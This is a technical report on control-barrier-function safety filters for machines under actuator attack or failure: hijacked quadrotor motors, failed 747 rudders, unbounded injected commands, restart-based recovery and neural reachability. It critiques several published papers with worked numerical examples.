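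Even if the attacker only switches motor 4 off, the strip is too thin for an alarm to help much. The level quadrotor can slow its descent at 2.5 m/s², so if it enters the 2.25 cm strip faster than 0.34 m/s, it crosses the height limit before it can stop. A usable barrier would subtract the stopping distance, as in the car example. Under a permanent attack with full reverse thrust, no stopping distance exists, because the quadrotor cannot slow its fall while it stays level.

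### The attack as a game

If the recovery condition holds throughout the strip, the secure inputs can protect the whole safe set against a permanent attack. The set therefore lies inside the viability kernel that HJ reachability would compute for that attack.

This casts doubt on Garg and colleagues' explanation that the permanent-attack controller crashed because its starting state did not meet the requirements of the 2021 method. If the new recovery condition held, that method could have protected the same safe set, including the starting state. The crash is therefore a further sign that the condition does not hold in the simulation.

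The main theorem uses the limits on attack length and spacing only to decide how long the recovery controller stays on, but these limits could also make the safe set larger. Garg and colleagues sketch a weaker condition that would make full use of them. During a single attack, h could fall no faster than a rate inversely proportional to T. For repeated attacks, the controller would also have to bring h back to at least c before the next attack.

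HJ reachability could handle this by adding a clock to the state and computing backwards through an attack and the gap that follows. The calculation is short for vertical motion alone. With the reversing motor, a level quadrotor hovering at 6.2 m falls 4.0 m during the attack and another 2.1 m while it brakes, so it stops just above the height limit. Braking takes about 0.5 seconds and climbing back takes about 1.4 seconds, so both fit within the 2.238-second gap. Raising the hover height from 5 to 6.2 m would be enough if the controller kept the quadrotor level and the motors responded instantly. In the full model, the clock would be a thirteenth variable, and a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁶ values.

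### What the alarm needs from the sensors

The alarm depends on small differences between readings, so even ordinary noise is a problem. With measurements one millisecond apart, an error of 1 mm in each height reading can change the estimated speed by 2 m/s. A longer interval reduces the effect of noise but increases the approximation error. If J is 10 m/s², the best interval is 20 milliseconds, but the combined error can still reach 0.2 m/s, almost 90 times the fastest descent the simulated alarm permits.

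A falsified sensor can defeat the alarm. If the height reading stays at 5 m while the quadrotor falls, r is zero, h appears large, and no alarm sounds. Garg and colleagues leave attacks on sensors, alone or combined with attacks on actuators, to future work. *Safety-Critical Control for Nonlinear Affine Systems with Robustness and Attack Recovery* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combines barrier-based detection with a controller that tolerates model errors, but it too considers only attacks on actuators.

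### Restarting the software to end an attack

Nothing in the model explains why an attack should end after T seconds. If the attacker has broken into the flight computer, a restart can impose that limit. In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) periodically replace the running software with a trusted copy. After each refresh, a safety controller brings the machine to a safe state before it resumes its mission and becomes vulnerable again. They use invariant sets to calculate how long the machine can operate between refreshes, and illustrate the method on a simulated quadrotor. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) also relies on inertia to keep a machine from becoming unsafe the instant its computer stops working.

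In *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart*, Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues restart the computer only after the controller crashes. They assume the software is designed to crash when it receives an attacker's faulty input. These restarts are less frequent than periodic ones but happen at unpredictable times. Until the crash, the attacker can control every actuator and alter all the sensor data, so no secure inputs remain.

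Their safety argument divides time into three phases and gives each a share of the margin:

- While the attacker is in control, h may fall by at most c₂.
- While the computer restarts and sends no commands, h may fall by at most c₁.
- Before the attacker can break in again, the clean controller must raise h back to at least c₁ + c₂.

If h is at least c₁ + c₂ when the attack begins, it is still non-negative when the restart ends. Barrier conditions on h' in each phase convert the allowances c₁ and c₂ into time limits. In a simulated warehouse, the temperature stayed between 20 and 30 °C through repeated attacks and restarts.

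A quadrotor can tolerate much less downtime than a warehouse. Niu and colleagues mention an engine controller that restarts in about 20 milliseconds. If a hovering quadrotor's motors stopped for that long, it would drop only 2 mm, but if the restart took one second, it would drop nearly 5 m.

The restarted computer also has to determine where the machine is. Niu and colleagues shorten this step by saving recent state estimates and reloading one from before the attacker could have gained control. This requires storage that survives the restart and prevents the attacker from altering earlier entries.

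A restart removes the attacker only from the computer that restarts, so restarting the flight computer does not stop an attacker who has taken over the electronics inside motor 4. In that case, the designer needs another reason to trust the limit T.

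## An airliner with failed rudders

A dead motor, unlike a hijacked one, behaves in only one way, so a designer can list the possible failures in advance and check a command against each of them. The paper on fault-tolerant CBFs that presented the wheeled robot's sensor defence also applies this method to actuators, in a simulation of a Boeing 747 whose rudders fail in flight.

### One matrix for each failure

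The aircraft model of Zhang and colleagues has four state variables: the side-slip angle β between the nose and the direction of travel, the yaw rate r at which the nose swings sideways, the roll rate p and the roll angle. Three rudder inputs act on them. The yaw rate follows

r' = a − 0.475u₁ − 0.5u₂ − 0.3u₃, with a = 0.598β − 0.115r − 0.0318p

where a is the drift, the rate at which r would change with all rudders centred. The yaw rate has to stay within ±0.025 radians per second, about 1.4° per second, to spare passengers and packages a rough flight. Exceeding this limit would not crash the aircraft. The numbers come from a textbook model that also appears in MathWorks' *Yaw Damper Design for a 747 Jet Aircraft*. That model has a single rudder, with the coefficient −0.475, so the other two are additions for the sake of the example.

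A failure pattern is now a diagonal matrix L with a 1 for each working rudder and a 0 for each dead one. The aircraft responds to Lu instead of u. The example has two patterns: L₁ = diag(1, 0, 1), in which the second rudder is dead, and L₂ = diag(0, 1, 1), in which the first is. The filter looks for one command u that satisfies the barrier condition for every pattern j:

∇h·(f(x) + g(x)L_j u) ≥ −α(h(x))

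The two limits give two barriers, 0.025 − r and 0.025 + r. With α(h) = h, each pattern therefore requires

−0.025 − r ≤ r' ≤ 0.025 − r

The controller doesn't have to find out which rudder has failed, or whether any has.

### A common command by hand

All three rudder coefficients in the yaw equation are negative, so deflecting any rudder in the positive direction lowers the yaw rate. Near the upper limit, the controller can deflect all three this way, far enough that the two working rudders keep the yaw rate within the limit whichever one is dead. The same argument works for any single barrier if the inputs have no limits and every failure pattern leaves at least one working actuator that affects h.

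When the yaw rate is at the upper limit, the side-slip is 0.01 radians and the aircraft is not rolling, the drift is 0.0031 rad/s². The rudders have to cancel at least that much. The table shows how much of the required push each of three commands delivers.

| Command | Deflections of rudders 1, 2 and 3 | All working | Second dead | First dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that suits a healthy aircraft | 0.15°, 0.16°, 0.09° | 100% | 56% | 60% |
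| Smallest that suits both failures | 0.21°, 0.20°, 0.26° | 157% | 100% | 100% |
| Third rudder alone | 0°, 0°, 0.59° | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A filter that assumes all rudders are working loses 44% of its push when the second rudder fails. If the drift stayed constant, the yaw rate would then settle about 10% above its limit. The fault-tolerant command prevents this, but it pushes 57% harder than necessary when no rudder has failed.

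Pushing too hard in one direction can break the limit on the other side. The controller can avoid this by using the third rudder, which works under both patterns. With the first two rudders centred and u₃ = (a + r)/0.3, the yaw rate follows r' = −r under both patterns, which satisfies both limits at every state.

Other commands that satisfy both patterns can be unsafe for a healthy aircraft. Suppose the yaw rate is at its lower limit and the drift is 0.1 rad/s². If the first and second rudders each contribute −0.075 rad/s², then r' is 0.025 if either fails. With both working, r' is −0.05 and the aircraft leaves the safe set. The healthy aircraft therefore needs its own constraint. The paper's general definition of the patterns includes the case with no failures, but the case study lists only the two failures.

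### Farkas' lemma

With a longer list, a common command may not exist, and trying out commands cannot prove that none does. Farkas' lemma turns the question into algebra. The first step is to write all the conditions as linear inequalities A(x)u ≤ b(x), with one row for each limit and pattern. Now multiply each row by a non-negative weight and add the rows up. If the weights make u cancel and leave a negative number on the right, the sum says that zero is at most a negative number, so no u can satisfy all the rows. The lemma adds the converse: whenever there is no common command, such weights exist. In symbols, a conflict at x means that some y satisfies

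y ≥ 0, Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0

For the two rudder failures, write s = a + r. The rows for L₁ are

−0.475u₁ − 0.3u₃ ≤ 0.025 − s and 0.475u₁ + 0.3u₃ ≤ 0.025 + s

Only these rows contain u₁, so u₁ cancels only if they have equal weights. The same is true of u₂ and the two rows for L₂. The right-hand sides of each pair add up to 0.05, so the total can never be negative and there is no conflict at any state.

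The result changes if any one of the three rudders may fail. Adding the upper-limit rows for the three single failures to twice the lower-limit row for the healthy aircraft cancels every u and leaves

0 ≤ 0.125 − s

When s exceeds 0.125, no common command exists. At the upper yaw limit, with no roll, this happens at side-slip angles above about 10°. If any two rudders may fail together, the threshold drops to 2.7°. A steeper α would raise both thresholds. The conflict comes entirely from uncertainty about which rudders have failed, since a controller with that information could always find a command.

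Zhang and colleagues state the test for a single barrier. Applying it to each yaw limit separately would miss this conflict, because there is always one command that satisfies the upper limit and another that satisfies the lower one.

### Searching for a proof with sums of squares

For this airliner, A is constant and b is linear in the state, so linear programming could answer the question. For a nonlinear machine, the designer has to rule out weights y at infinitely many states x. Sum-of-squares programming can do this if the functions are polynomials. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, is never negative.

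The program looks for three polynomials in x and y that add up to zero everywhere:

φ + χ + ψ = 0

- φ is built from quantities that would be non-negative at a conflict inside the safe set, namely h, the weights y and −bᵀy. It adds up products of these, each multiplied by a sum of squares.
- χ is an even power of bᵀy, which would be positive at a conflict.
- ψ consists of multiples of the entries of Aᵀy, which would be zero there.

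The total would be positive at any conflict, so an identity that makes it zero everywhere proves there are no conflicts. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees such an identity exists whenever there are no conflicts, but the polynomials may have a very high degree. In practice, the designer sets a maximum degree and a computer searches for the coefficients by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. If the search fails, there may be a conflict, or the maximum degree may be too low.

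The amount of computation depends on the total number of states and weights. A sum of squares of degree 2d in v variables needs a matrix with (v + d)!/(v!·d!) rows. The example has four states and four weights, so it needs 45 rows at degree four and 165 at degree six. A 12-variable aircraft with seven failure patterns and two limits would have 26 variables and need 378 and 3,654 rows at those degrees. At a fixed degree, the matrix grows far more slowly than an HJ grid. However, the number of possible products in φ doubles with every added constraint, from 128 in the example to 131,072 for the aircraft. Programs usually try only some of these products, so they can miss a proof.

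### Rudders with limited travel

The test also assumes that the rudders can move as far as the controller commands. Real rudders have limited travel, so a barrier that passes the test can still fail, as the time-gap rule did for the braking car.

If each rudder could deflect only 5°, an aircraft whose second rudder had failed could produce at most 0.068 rad/s² of corrective yaw acceleration. At the upper yaw-rate limit, the effect of a side-slip of more than 6.8° would exceed that correction, and no command could keep the yaw rate from rising. The published safe set includes these states because it restricts only the yaw rate.

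Farkas' lemma can account for such limits, since u₁ ≤ 5° is another linear row. Three rudders would add six rows and six weights. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) includes input limits in the sum-of-squares conditions it uses to search for a control law and its safety proof together.

### The simulated failures

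In the 2022 simulation, the second rudder stopped working from time step 10 to step 100, then recovered just as the first rudder failed permanently. The fault-tolerant controller kept the yaw rate within its limits and brought it to zero. The baseline controller, which was designed as if every rudder worked, exceeded the yaw rate limit after the first failure.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues added a little noise and used a stronger baseline, the detect-and-recompute controller from the wheeled-robot test, which now checked yaw-rate readings for signs of a failed rudder. It identified the failures but still broke the limit. One likely reason is its detection threshold of 0.02, which is 80% of the distance from zero to the limit. A lower threshold might have kept it within the limit, though with more false alarms, but the paper doesn't test one.

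The theory for failed actuators assumes that the controller knows the whole state, but the simulated aircraft measures only its yaw rate, r. An estimator works out the side-slip and roll by predicting the effect of each command, and an undetected failure makes those predictions wrong. The barrier conditions leave no margin for this error. Using only the third rudder would avoid the problem, since its effect is the same under both failure patterns. But when that rudder alone holds r at zero, the model's side-slip and roll oscillate with a period of 13 seconds and take about a minute to lose half their amplitude.

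CBFs have also reached real aircraft: *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on the VISTA F-16 jet.

### Partial, stuck and hostile rudders

*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) distinguishes among actuators that have failed completely, lost part of their effect, or frozen in place. Partial loss needs no extra constraints here if only one rudder is affected. A rudder at 60% strength produces a yaw acceleration between those of a working rudder and a failed one, so a command that satisfies the constraints for both of those cases also satisfies them for any partial loss.

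A stuck rudder does not fit the list, because it keeps pushing no matter what the controller commands. If the second rudder froze at 5°, it would add a constant −0.044 rad/s² to the yaw acceleration. With the third-rudder formula, the yaw rate would then settle at −0.044 rad/s, well past the limit.

A hostile rudder can make the same push in whichever direction does more harm. If the second rudder is hostile and each rudder can deflect 5°, the other two have only 0.024 rad/s² left after cancelling its push, compared with 0.068 rad/s² if the second rudder is dead. The largest side-slip at which they can hold the upper limit falls from 6.8° to 2.6°. The filter also needs a steeper α, because the hostile rudder's pushes span 0.087 rad/s² and α(h) = h leaves only 0.05 rad/s² between the two limits.

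Niu and colleagues simulate a worse attack on the same model with its single original rudder. The attacker controls the rudder for up to two steps of 0.05 seconds, and recovery takes up to two more steps with a backup controller or four with a restart. Because no secure rudder remains and the flight starts exactly at the yaw limit, they allow violations within a budget of 0.02 for each attack. In simulation, the violations used 0.0038 of this budget with a backup controller and 0.0104 with a restart. The budget is loose, though, since the published parameters guarantee only that the yaw rate stays below 0.63 rad/s, about 25 times the limit.

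### What an HJ computation would add

A grid can handle four state variables. With 100 points per variable, the value function has 100 million values, which take 400 megabytes to store. HJ reachability would find the largest safe set for the actual rudder limits. This set would exclude states where side-slip already overpowers the rudders and states from which the aircraft cannot avoid entering such a state.

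The failure pattern can take the place of the disturbance. If the controller has to choose before it knows the pattern, the HJ equation contains

max over u of min over j of ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)L_j u)

which again asks for one command that suits every failure. If it knows the pattern, the minimum comes first and the controller chooses a separate command for each. The order matters because L_j multiplies u, as it did when an attacker could reverse the sign of the car's motor. Computing both safe sets would show how much room the aircraft gains from instant failure detection.

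Both versions let the failure change from moment to moment, which is a harsher assumption than a permanent rudder failure. If failures are permanent and the controller detects them immediately, the designer could compute one value function for each failure pattern. A final computation for the healthy aircraft would use the smallest of these values as its margin ℓ, so that the aircraft never enters a state from which it could not recover if one of the listed failures occurred.

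## Injected actuator commands with no known size limit

A failed rudder can do only what its failure pattern allows, and a hijacked motor can push no harder than its range permits. An attacker who alters a command on its way to the actuator may face no limit that the designer knows. The usual model adds an injected command d to the controller's command u:

x' = f(x) + g(x)(u + d)

The controller cannot measure the injected command d. If d is bounded, a filter can limit the damage even without knowing the bound, but if d can keep growing, the filter's correction has to grow with it.

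### How far a bounded attack can push the machine

Consider a cart rolling towards a wall. Unlike the braking car, it responds instantly, so u is its speed of approach. With h as the distance to the wall in metres,

h' = −u − d

An ordinary CBF filter with α(h) = h enforces u ≤ h. If the driver keeps pressing forward and the attacker adds a constant 2 m/s to the filter's output, then h' = −h − 2, and the cart heads for a point 2 m behind the wall.

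Input-to-state safety is a weaker property than forward invariance. It allows the machine to leave the safe set, but only as far as an enlarged set whose size depends on the largest injected command, δ. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, obtain this property from an existing CBF by adding a push in the direction that raises h. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, give the push an adjustable strength. Let a = |∇h·g| be the barrier's sensitivity to the input. With α(h) = λh, the filter requires

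∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −λh + a²/ε

The attack can lower h at a rate of at most aδ. Completing the square gives

a²/ε − aδ = (a/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4

So h' ≥ −λh − εδ²/4, and h stops falling at −εδ²/(4λ) at the latest.

For the cart, a and λ are both 1. With ε = 1, an attack of 2 m/s takes the cart at most 1 m past the wall. With ε = 0.25, the guaranteed limit falls to 0.25 m, but the filter stops the cart 4 m short of the wall when there is no attack. Alan and colleagues reduce this gap by letting ε grow with h, so the push is strong only near the boundary. With ε = 0.25e^h, the cart could come within 1.2 m of the wall, and the push at the wall would be as strong as with a constant ε = 0.25. They applied the method to a cruise controller for a heavy truck.

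The extra push matters most where the input's effect grows with the state. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, x' = −x + x²(u + d) and x must not exceed 2. Setting u = 0 is safe without an attack, but a constant attack d = 1 then drives x from 2 to infinity in 0.69 seconds. With u = −x², the same attack cannot push x beyond 2.25.

The filter doesn't contain the disturbance bound δ. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, contrast this with robust safety, which needs a known, bounded set of disturbances. But the designer needs δ to calculate how far outside the safe set the machine might go, and the enlargement of that set grows with δ². Kolathaya and Ames concede that the guarantee means little for very large disturbances, which can take the machine far into the unsafe region. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State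 Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to robots whose input disturbances are bounded.

### A compensation that outgrows the attack

Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs*, drop the bound on size and assume a limit on growth:

|d(t)| ≤ Γe^(κt)

The controller needs neither Γ nor κ. The assumption covers constant, polynomial and exponential attacks, including ones that jump suddenly. It excludes impulses and anything that grows faster than exponentially. *Resilient Output Containment under Undisclosed Leader Dynamics and Actuator Attacks* (2026) also doesn't require the attack's magnitude, but the controller's designer has to choose a known limit on how the attack grows with the state.

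Their attack-resilient CBF replaces the fixed push with one that strengthens itself:

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −λh + a²e^η/(a + φ), with η' = ka

Here k is a positive constant and φ is a small positive function of time that prevents division by zero and soon becomes negligible. Once φ is negligible, the last term is ae^η, which is enough to cancel any injected command smaller than e^η. Wherever a stays above κ/k, e^η grows faster than the attack can.

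Suppose the cart is at the wall when the attacker adds 2 m/s, and take λ = k = 1, with η starting at zero and φ negligible. If the filter corrects no more than it has to,

h' = −h + e^t − 2, so h = e^t/2 + 3e^(−t)/2 − 2

The compensation overtakes the attack after 0.69 seconds. By then the cart has reached its furthest point, 27 cm past the wall, and it is back at the wall after 1.1 seconds.

Rajabinezhad and Zuo call this uniform ultimate safety. For any closed and bounded set of starting states inside the safe set, there are finite numbers b and T such that h ≥ −b until time T and h ≥ 0 from then on. Their proof first uses input-to-state safety, which applies because even a growing attack is bounded over any finite time. Once the compensation exceeds the attack by some margin λl, h satisfies h' ≥ −λ(h − l). A machine that starts this second phase at h = −l returns to the safe set within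 (ln 2)/λ seconds.

The theorem guarantees that b and T exist, but a designer who doesn't know Γ and κ cannot calculate them. For a constant attack of D m/s with D > 1, the cart goes D − √(2D − 1) metres past the wall and returns after ln(2D − 1) seconds. If D is 30 instead of 2, the cart goes 22 m past the wall and returns after 4.1 seconds.

The safety guarantee also depends on where the attack enters. *Certified Resilient Collision-free Control Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Rajabinezhad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar compensation to protect a fleet of robots, but its attacker corrupts the command before it reaches the safety filter, whereas the attacker in the 2026 model alters the filter's output. The filter in the 2025 paper can therefore handle the corrupted command like any other unsafe one, and the paper can claim collision avoidance at all times.

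### The simulations

Rajabinezhad and Zuo tested a scalar system, x' = x + x(u + d) with the limit x ≤ 1, and a robot arm that should settle at a length of 1.5 m without exceeding 2 m. In both tests, the QP also contained a relaxable constraint that steers the system towards its target.

| Test | Injected command | Comparison filter | Attack-resilient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar system | Four phases, at most 5.75 | Ordinary CBF: leaves the safe set and becomes unstable | Stays inside |
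| Scalar system | Rises from 30.4 to 43.2, then switches between 6 and 14 | None | Leaves briefly, returns and stays inside |
| Robot arm | Two bounded attacks | Input-to-state safe CBF: stays inside | Stays inside |
| Robot arm | Two unbounded attacks | Input-to-state safe CBF: exceeds 2 m and keeps extending | Stays inside |

The abstract also contains a claim of improvement over robust CLF-CBF controllers, but the published comparisons don't include such a controller. Both attacks in the scalar test are bounded and end within 18 seconds, although the test's title refers to unbounded attacks. A robust filter designed for an injected command of 43.2 might have prevented the excursion.

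The arm simulation is the real test of growing attacks, but its printed barrier constraint has a sign error. The constraint adds the compensation where the theorem subtracts it, so it loosens as the gain rises. If the simulation used the printed formula, it was probably the steering constraint that kept the arm within its limit.

### A gain that never falls

Since a cannot be negative, η can only rise. For the cart, a is always 1, so the gain rises whether or not anyone attacks. If the cart starts at the wall and no one attacks, the filter would still drive it 11 km away within ten seconds. The arm has the same problem if its gain follows the same rule, because the force on it always has the same effect on its acceleration. With the correct sign, the filter would eventually prevent the arm from resting at 1.5 m.

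The scalar system avoids this because its sensitivity is |x|, which vanishes at the target x = 0. But the gain may then be too small when an attack comes. Suppose a controller holds the state close to zero, where η hardly rises. The attacker waits until the growth limit allows a command larger than e^η, injects it until x passes 1, and then lets the state return. The attacker can repeat this with ever larger commands, so there is no time T after which the system stays safe. The proof rules this out by requiring the gain to stay larger than the attack after some finite time, which the stated assumptions do not ensure.

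The sensitivity has to stay large enough for the gain to keep up, but then the filter keeps getting more conservative. Letting the gain fall during quiet periods would make the filter less conservative, but the proof requires a gain that never falls.

Actuator limits make the problem worse. They apply to u + d, the sum the actuator receives. Rajabinezhad and Zuo guarantee safety only while the QP can satisfy the barrier constraint within those limits. They argue that the sum stays bounded once the compensation has caught up, but it doesn't stay bounded in the cart example. If the cart could retreat at no more than 5 m/s, its filter would run out of valid commands after 2.3 seconds, even without an attack.

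### Permanent safety without a known bound

Not knowing the size of the attack does not by itself force a violation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, use a push that depends on the distance to the boundary instead of on a gain that has to build up:

h' ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h)

Here β is another increasing function, and the condition applies before the disturbance is added. The second term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so it exceeds any bounded disturbance before the machine reaches the boundary. With α(h) = h and β(1/h) = 1/h, an attack of 2 m/s can bring the cart no closer than 41 cm to the wall, and an attack of 30 m/s no closer than 3.3 cm. An exponentially growing attack is also bounded over any finite time, so it would never bring the cart to the wall either.

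This only works if the motor can match the attack and the controller reacts continuously. Suppose the filter updates 100 times a second, and an attack of 30 m/s begins while the cart rests 1 m from the wall. With the driver pressing forward, the cart is past the wall 40 milliseconds later. 1/h is negative there, so the filter allows the cart to move even further. Wang and colleagues suggest using 1/(h + σ) with a small constant σ, but they choose σ from a known upper bound on the disturbance.

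### When a temporary violation is acceptable

If h measures the distance to a wall, a return to h ≥ 0 comes too late, because the crash has already happened. Violating a more cautious barrier can also lead to a crash. If the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 28.6 m from the wall, its stopping distance, an attack that cancels its brakes for half a second makes it hit the wall at 11.8 m/s. To compensate by moving the boundary back by b, the designer would have to know b.

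A spacing rule can be more forgiving. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, consider cars that enter a section of a roundabout too close together to merge safely. This does no harm if they restore the gap before the merging point. The designer chooses a schedule s(t) that rises from the present negative value of h to zero at the required time, and the filter enforces

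h' ≥ s' − α(h − s)

This keeps h at or above the schedule. Chen and colleagues also adjust the shape of the schedule so that the car can follow it within its acceleration limits. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), a simulated system with limited input returned to its safe set in 0.528 seconds, within the 2.324-second bound calculated in advance. Neither result covers an attack of unknown size, but both provide a recovery time that a designer can compare with a deadline.

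Voltage limits often allow short violations. IBM's *Voltage and frequency limits* requires a server's supply to stay between 10% below and 6% above its rated voltage. A disturbance may take it as far as 18% below or 15% above if it returns to the normal range within 0.5 seconds. For a 200 V server, the normal range is 180 to 212 V and the temporary range is 164 to 230 V. Uniform ultimate safety also allows a limited excursion followed by a return, but a guarantee that b and T are finite does not show that they meet these limits.

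### A microgrid hit by impulses

Abdirash and Cui (2025), in *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees*, use barriers to keep voltages and currents within limits in a small direct-current grid. Each converter solves its own QP from local measurements, so an attacker cannot disrupt the controllers by blocking messages between them. For a converter with voltage v, the barrier is

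B = 1/((v − v_min)(v_max − v))

which grows to infinity at both limits.

They represent attacks as impulses that knock the grid away from its operating point. Such attacks can escape detectors that add up errors over time. An ideal impulse changes the state instantly and is then over, so the controller only has to bring the grid back from wherever it lands. If the voltages and currents are still within their limits, the barrier keeps them there. The theorem holds only strictly inside the safe set, so it does not apply if the impulse has pushed a voltage or current past its limit. It also does not cover a false command that continues.

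Rajabinezhad and Zuo's theorem covers continuing commands but excludes ideal impulses. The distinction is less sharp for real pulses, which have finite height and length. One converter in the simulated microgrid has an output capacitance of 0.09 millifarads, so an extra 10 A for 100 microseconds would raise its voltage by about 11 V, a third of its normal 32.6 V.

Abdirash and Cui start their simulated grid far from its operating point, with the shared bus at 1 V rather than 32 V, and report no injected attack. Their controller brought the bus to 32.32 V, while a stabilising controller without barriers violated the safety limits and left the bus at 39.55 V. The test shows recovery from a large displacement, but not how the controller performs under repeated pulses or with a converter that keeps receiving false commands.

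### What HJ reachability requires

HJ reachability needs a bounded set of attacks before the computation starts, but it then guarantees that a system starting inside the viability kernel can avoid any violation. If the cart's controller can choose any speed up to 5 m/s in either direction and the attacker can add at most 2 m/s, the kernel contains every position in front of the wall. The controller can always hold the cart there, so it doesn't need time to adapt.

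If the attacker can add 7 m/s, the cart loses 2 m every second even when it retreats at full speed. It has to start at least 20 m away to stay safe for ten seconds, and no starting distance keeps it safe forever. Choi and colleagues note that when the kernel is empty, nothing can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance.

A designer who knows Γ and κ can model a growing attack by adding time to the state. If the attack can reach e^(0.5t) m/s, a cart that starts at the wall and retreats at full speed stays safe for only 5.3 seconds. It would have to start 245 m from the wall to stay safe for ten seconds. Over an infinite horizon the kernel is empty, and an attack-resilient CBF with the same motor could not keep the cart safe either.

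## Robots with too many state variables for a grid

The cart has one state variable, so its viability kernel can be found with a line of algebra. Most machines have more state variables, and HJ reachability usually needs a grid to handle them. With 100 points per variable, each added variable makes the grid 100 times larger. The table assumes four bytes per value and a computer that updates a billion values per second.

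| State variables | Example | Values | Storage | One backward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dubins car | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | Full quadrotor | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

A coarser grid doesn't help much. With 10 points per variable, the full quadrotor model still needs 10¹² values, and for heights between 0 and 9 m, the grid points are a metre apart.

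In his TU Berlin dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Bojan Derajić puts the practical limit for a grid at about five or six state variables. Each value function also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to recompute the function.

A CBF filter evaluates its constraints only at the machine's present state. For the full quadrotor, the QP has four unknowns, one for each rotor, and the 12 state variables enter it only through the values of ∇h·f, ∇h·g and α(h). The time to solve it depends mainly on the number of inputs and constraints. Protecting a CBF filter against attacks often adds constraints, such as one for each fault pattern, whereas HJ reachability needs extra state variables to track several plausible states.

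Finding a valid h remains the hard part. Sum-of-squares programming can check a candidate if the model is polynomial, but someone has to propose the candidate first.

### A filter that rarely calls a solver

Even for a small QP, a solver in a flight controller must be certified for every flight scenario and may fail to finish in time, as Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. They replace most of the solver's work with a formula.

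Write the constraints as Gu ≥ q, with one row for each. At the solution, some constraints hold with equality. These are the active ones. If G_A and q_A contain only the active rows, the filtered command is

u = u_nom + G_Aᵀλ, with λ = (G_A G_Aᵀ)⁻¹(q_A − G_A u_nom)

When only one row is active, this is the one-constraint correction from the start of the report. We still have to find out which constraints are active, but a guess is easy to check. The guess is right if no entry of λ is negative and u strictly satisfies all the other constraints.

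Suppose a robot approaches the corner between two walls, and the filter limits its speed to 1 m/s towards the first wall and 2 m/s towards the second. The driver asks for 3 m/s towards the first and 1 m/s towards the second. If we assume that only the first limit is active, the formula gives 1 m/s towards each wall, with λ = 2. This assumption is correct because λ is positive and the speed towards the second wall is below 2 m/s.

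A machine moves continuously, so the constraints active at one step are usually still active at the next. The program reuses its last guess about which constraints are active until the check fails, and only then calls a solver or searches through the possible combinations. Mestres and colleagues simulated three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with nine inputs, 54 barrier constraints and 18 input limits. The program called the solver in 112 of 2,000 steps and was 6.74 times faster on average than solving the QP at every step. In an aircraft simulation with limits on the roll and yaw rates, it searched for the active constraints in only 8 of 3,000 steps.

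Searching through the possible sets of active constraints works for the aircraft because it has two inputs, so at most two constraints can be active in the cases the theory covers. For the quadrotors, there are 85 billion ways to choose nine active constraints out of 72.

The formula gives exactly the same command as the QP, so it has the same safety guarantee. Like the QP, it works only if a solution exists. In the aircraft simulation, Mestres and colleagues ensured this by letting the program relax constraints at a penalty, but the guarantee lapses whenever the program relaxes a barrier constraint.

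### A neural network in place of the grid

A neural network can store an approximate value function in far less space than a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, multiplies the network's output by the remaining time and adds ℓ to get V, so V equals ℓ when no time is left. Training adjusts the network so that V comes closer to satisfying the HJ equation at randomly chosen states, starting with short horizons and gradually lengthening them.

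A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about half a million weights, which take up 2 megabytes. A grid for a machine with eight state variables would need 10¹⁶ values, or 40 petabytes. But the network satisfies the equation only approximately, and only at states sampled during training. Near the boundary of the safe set, a small error can change the sign of V and make an unsafe state look safe.

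Random states seldom lie near that boundary, so Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate training states from trajectories that only just stay safe. Such a trajectory touches the edge of the constraint set without crossing it, so the margin and its rate of change are both zero at the moment of contact. They find the commands that lead up to this moment using Pontryagin's principle, a classical result about optimal control.

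In the braking car example, the margin is the distance p, which changes at the rate −v, so a trajectory that just touches the wall must arrive with v = 0. The principle gives each state variable a weight that measures how a small change in that variable would affect the final margin. At the wall, the weights are 1 for distance and 0 for speed. One second earlier, the weight on speed is −1, since a car that is 1 m/s faster ends up 1 m further forward. The best command is therefore full braking. Tracing the motion back in time from the wall gives 7 m/s at 3.5 m, 14 m/s at 14 m and 20 m/s at 28.6 m. These points, computed without a grid, lie on the curve p = v²/(2a), which is the boundary of the viability kernel.

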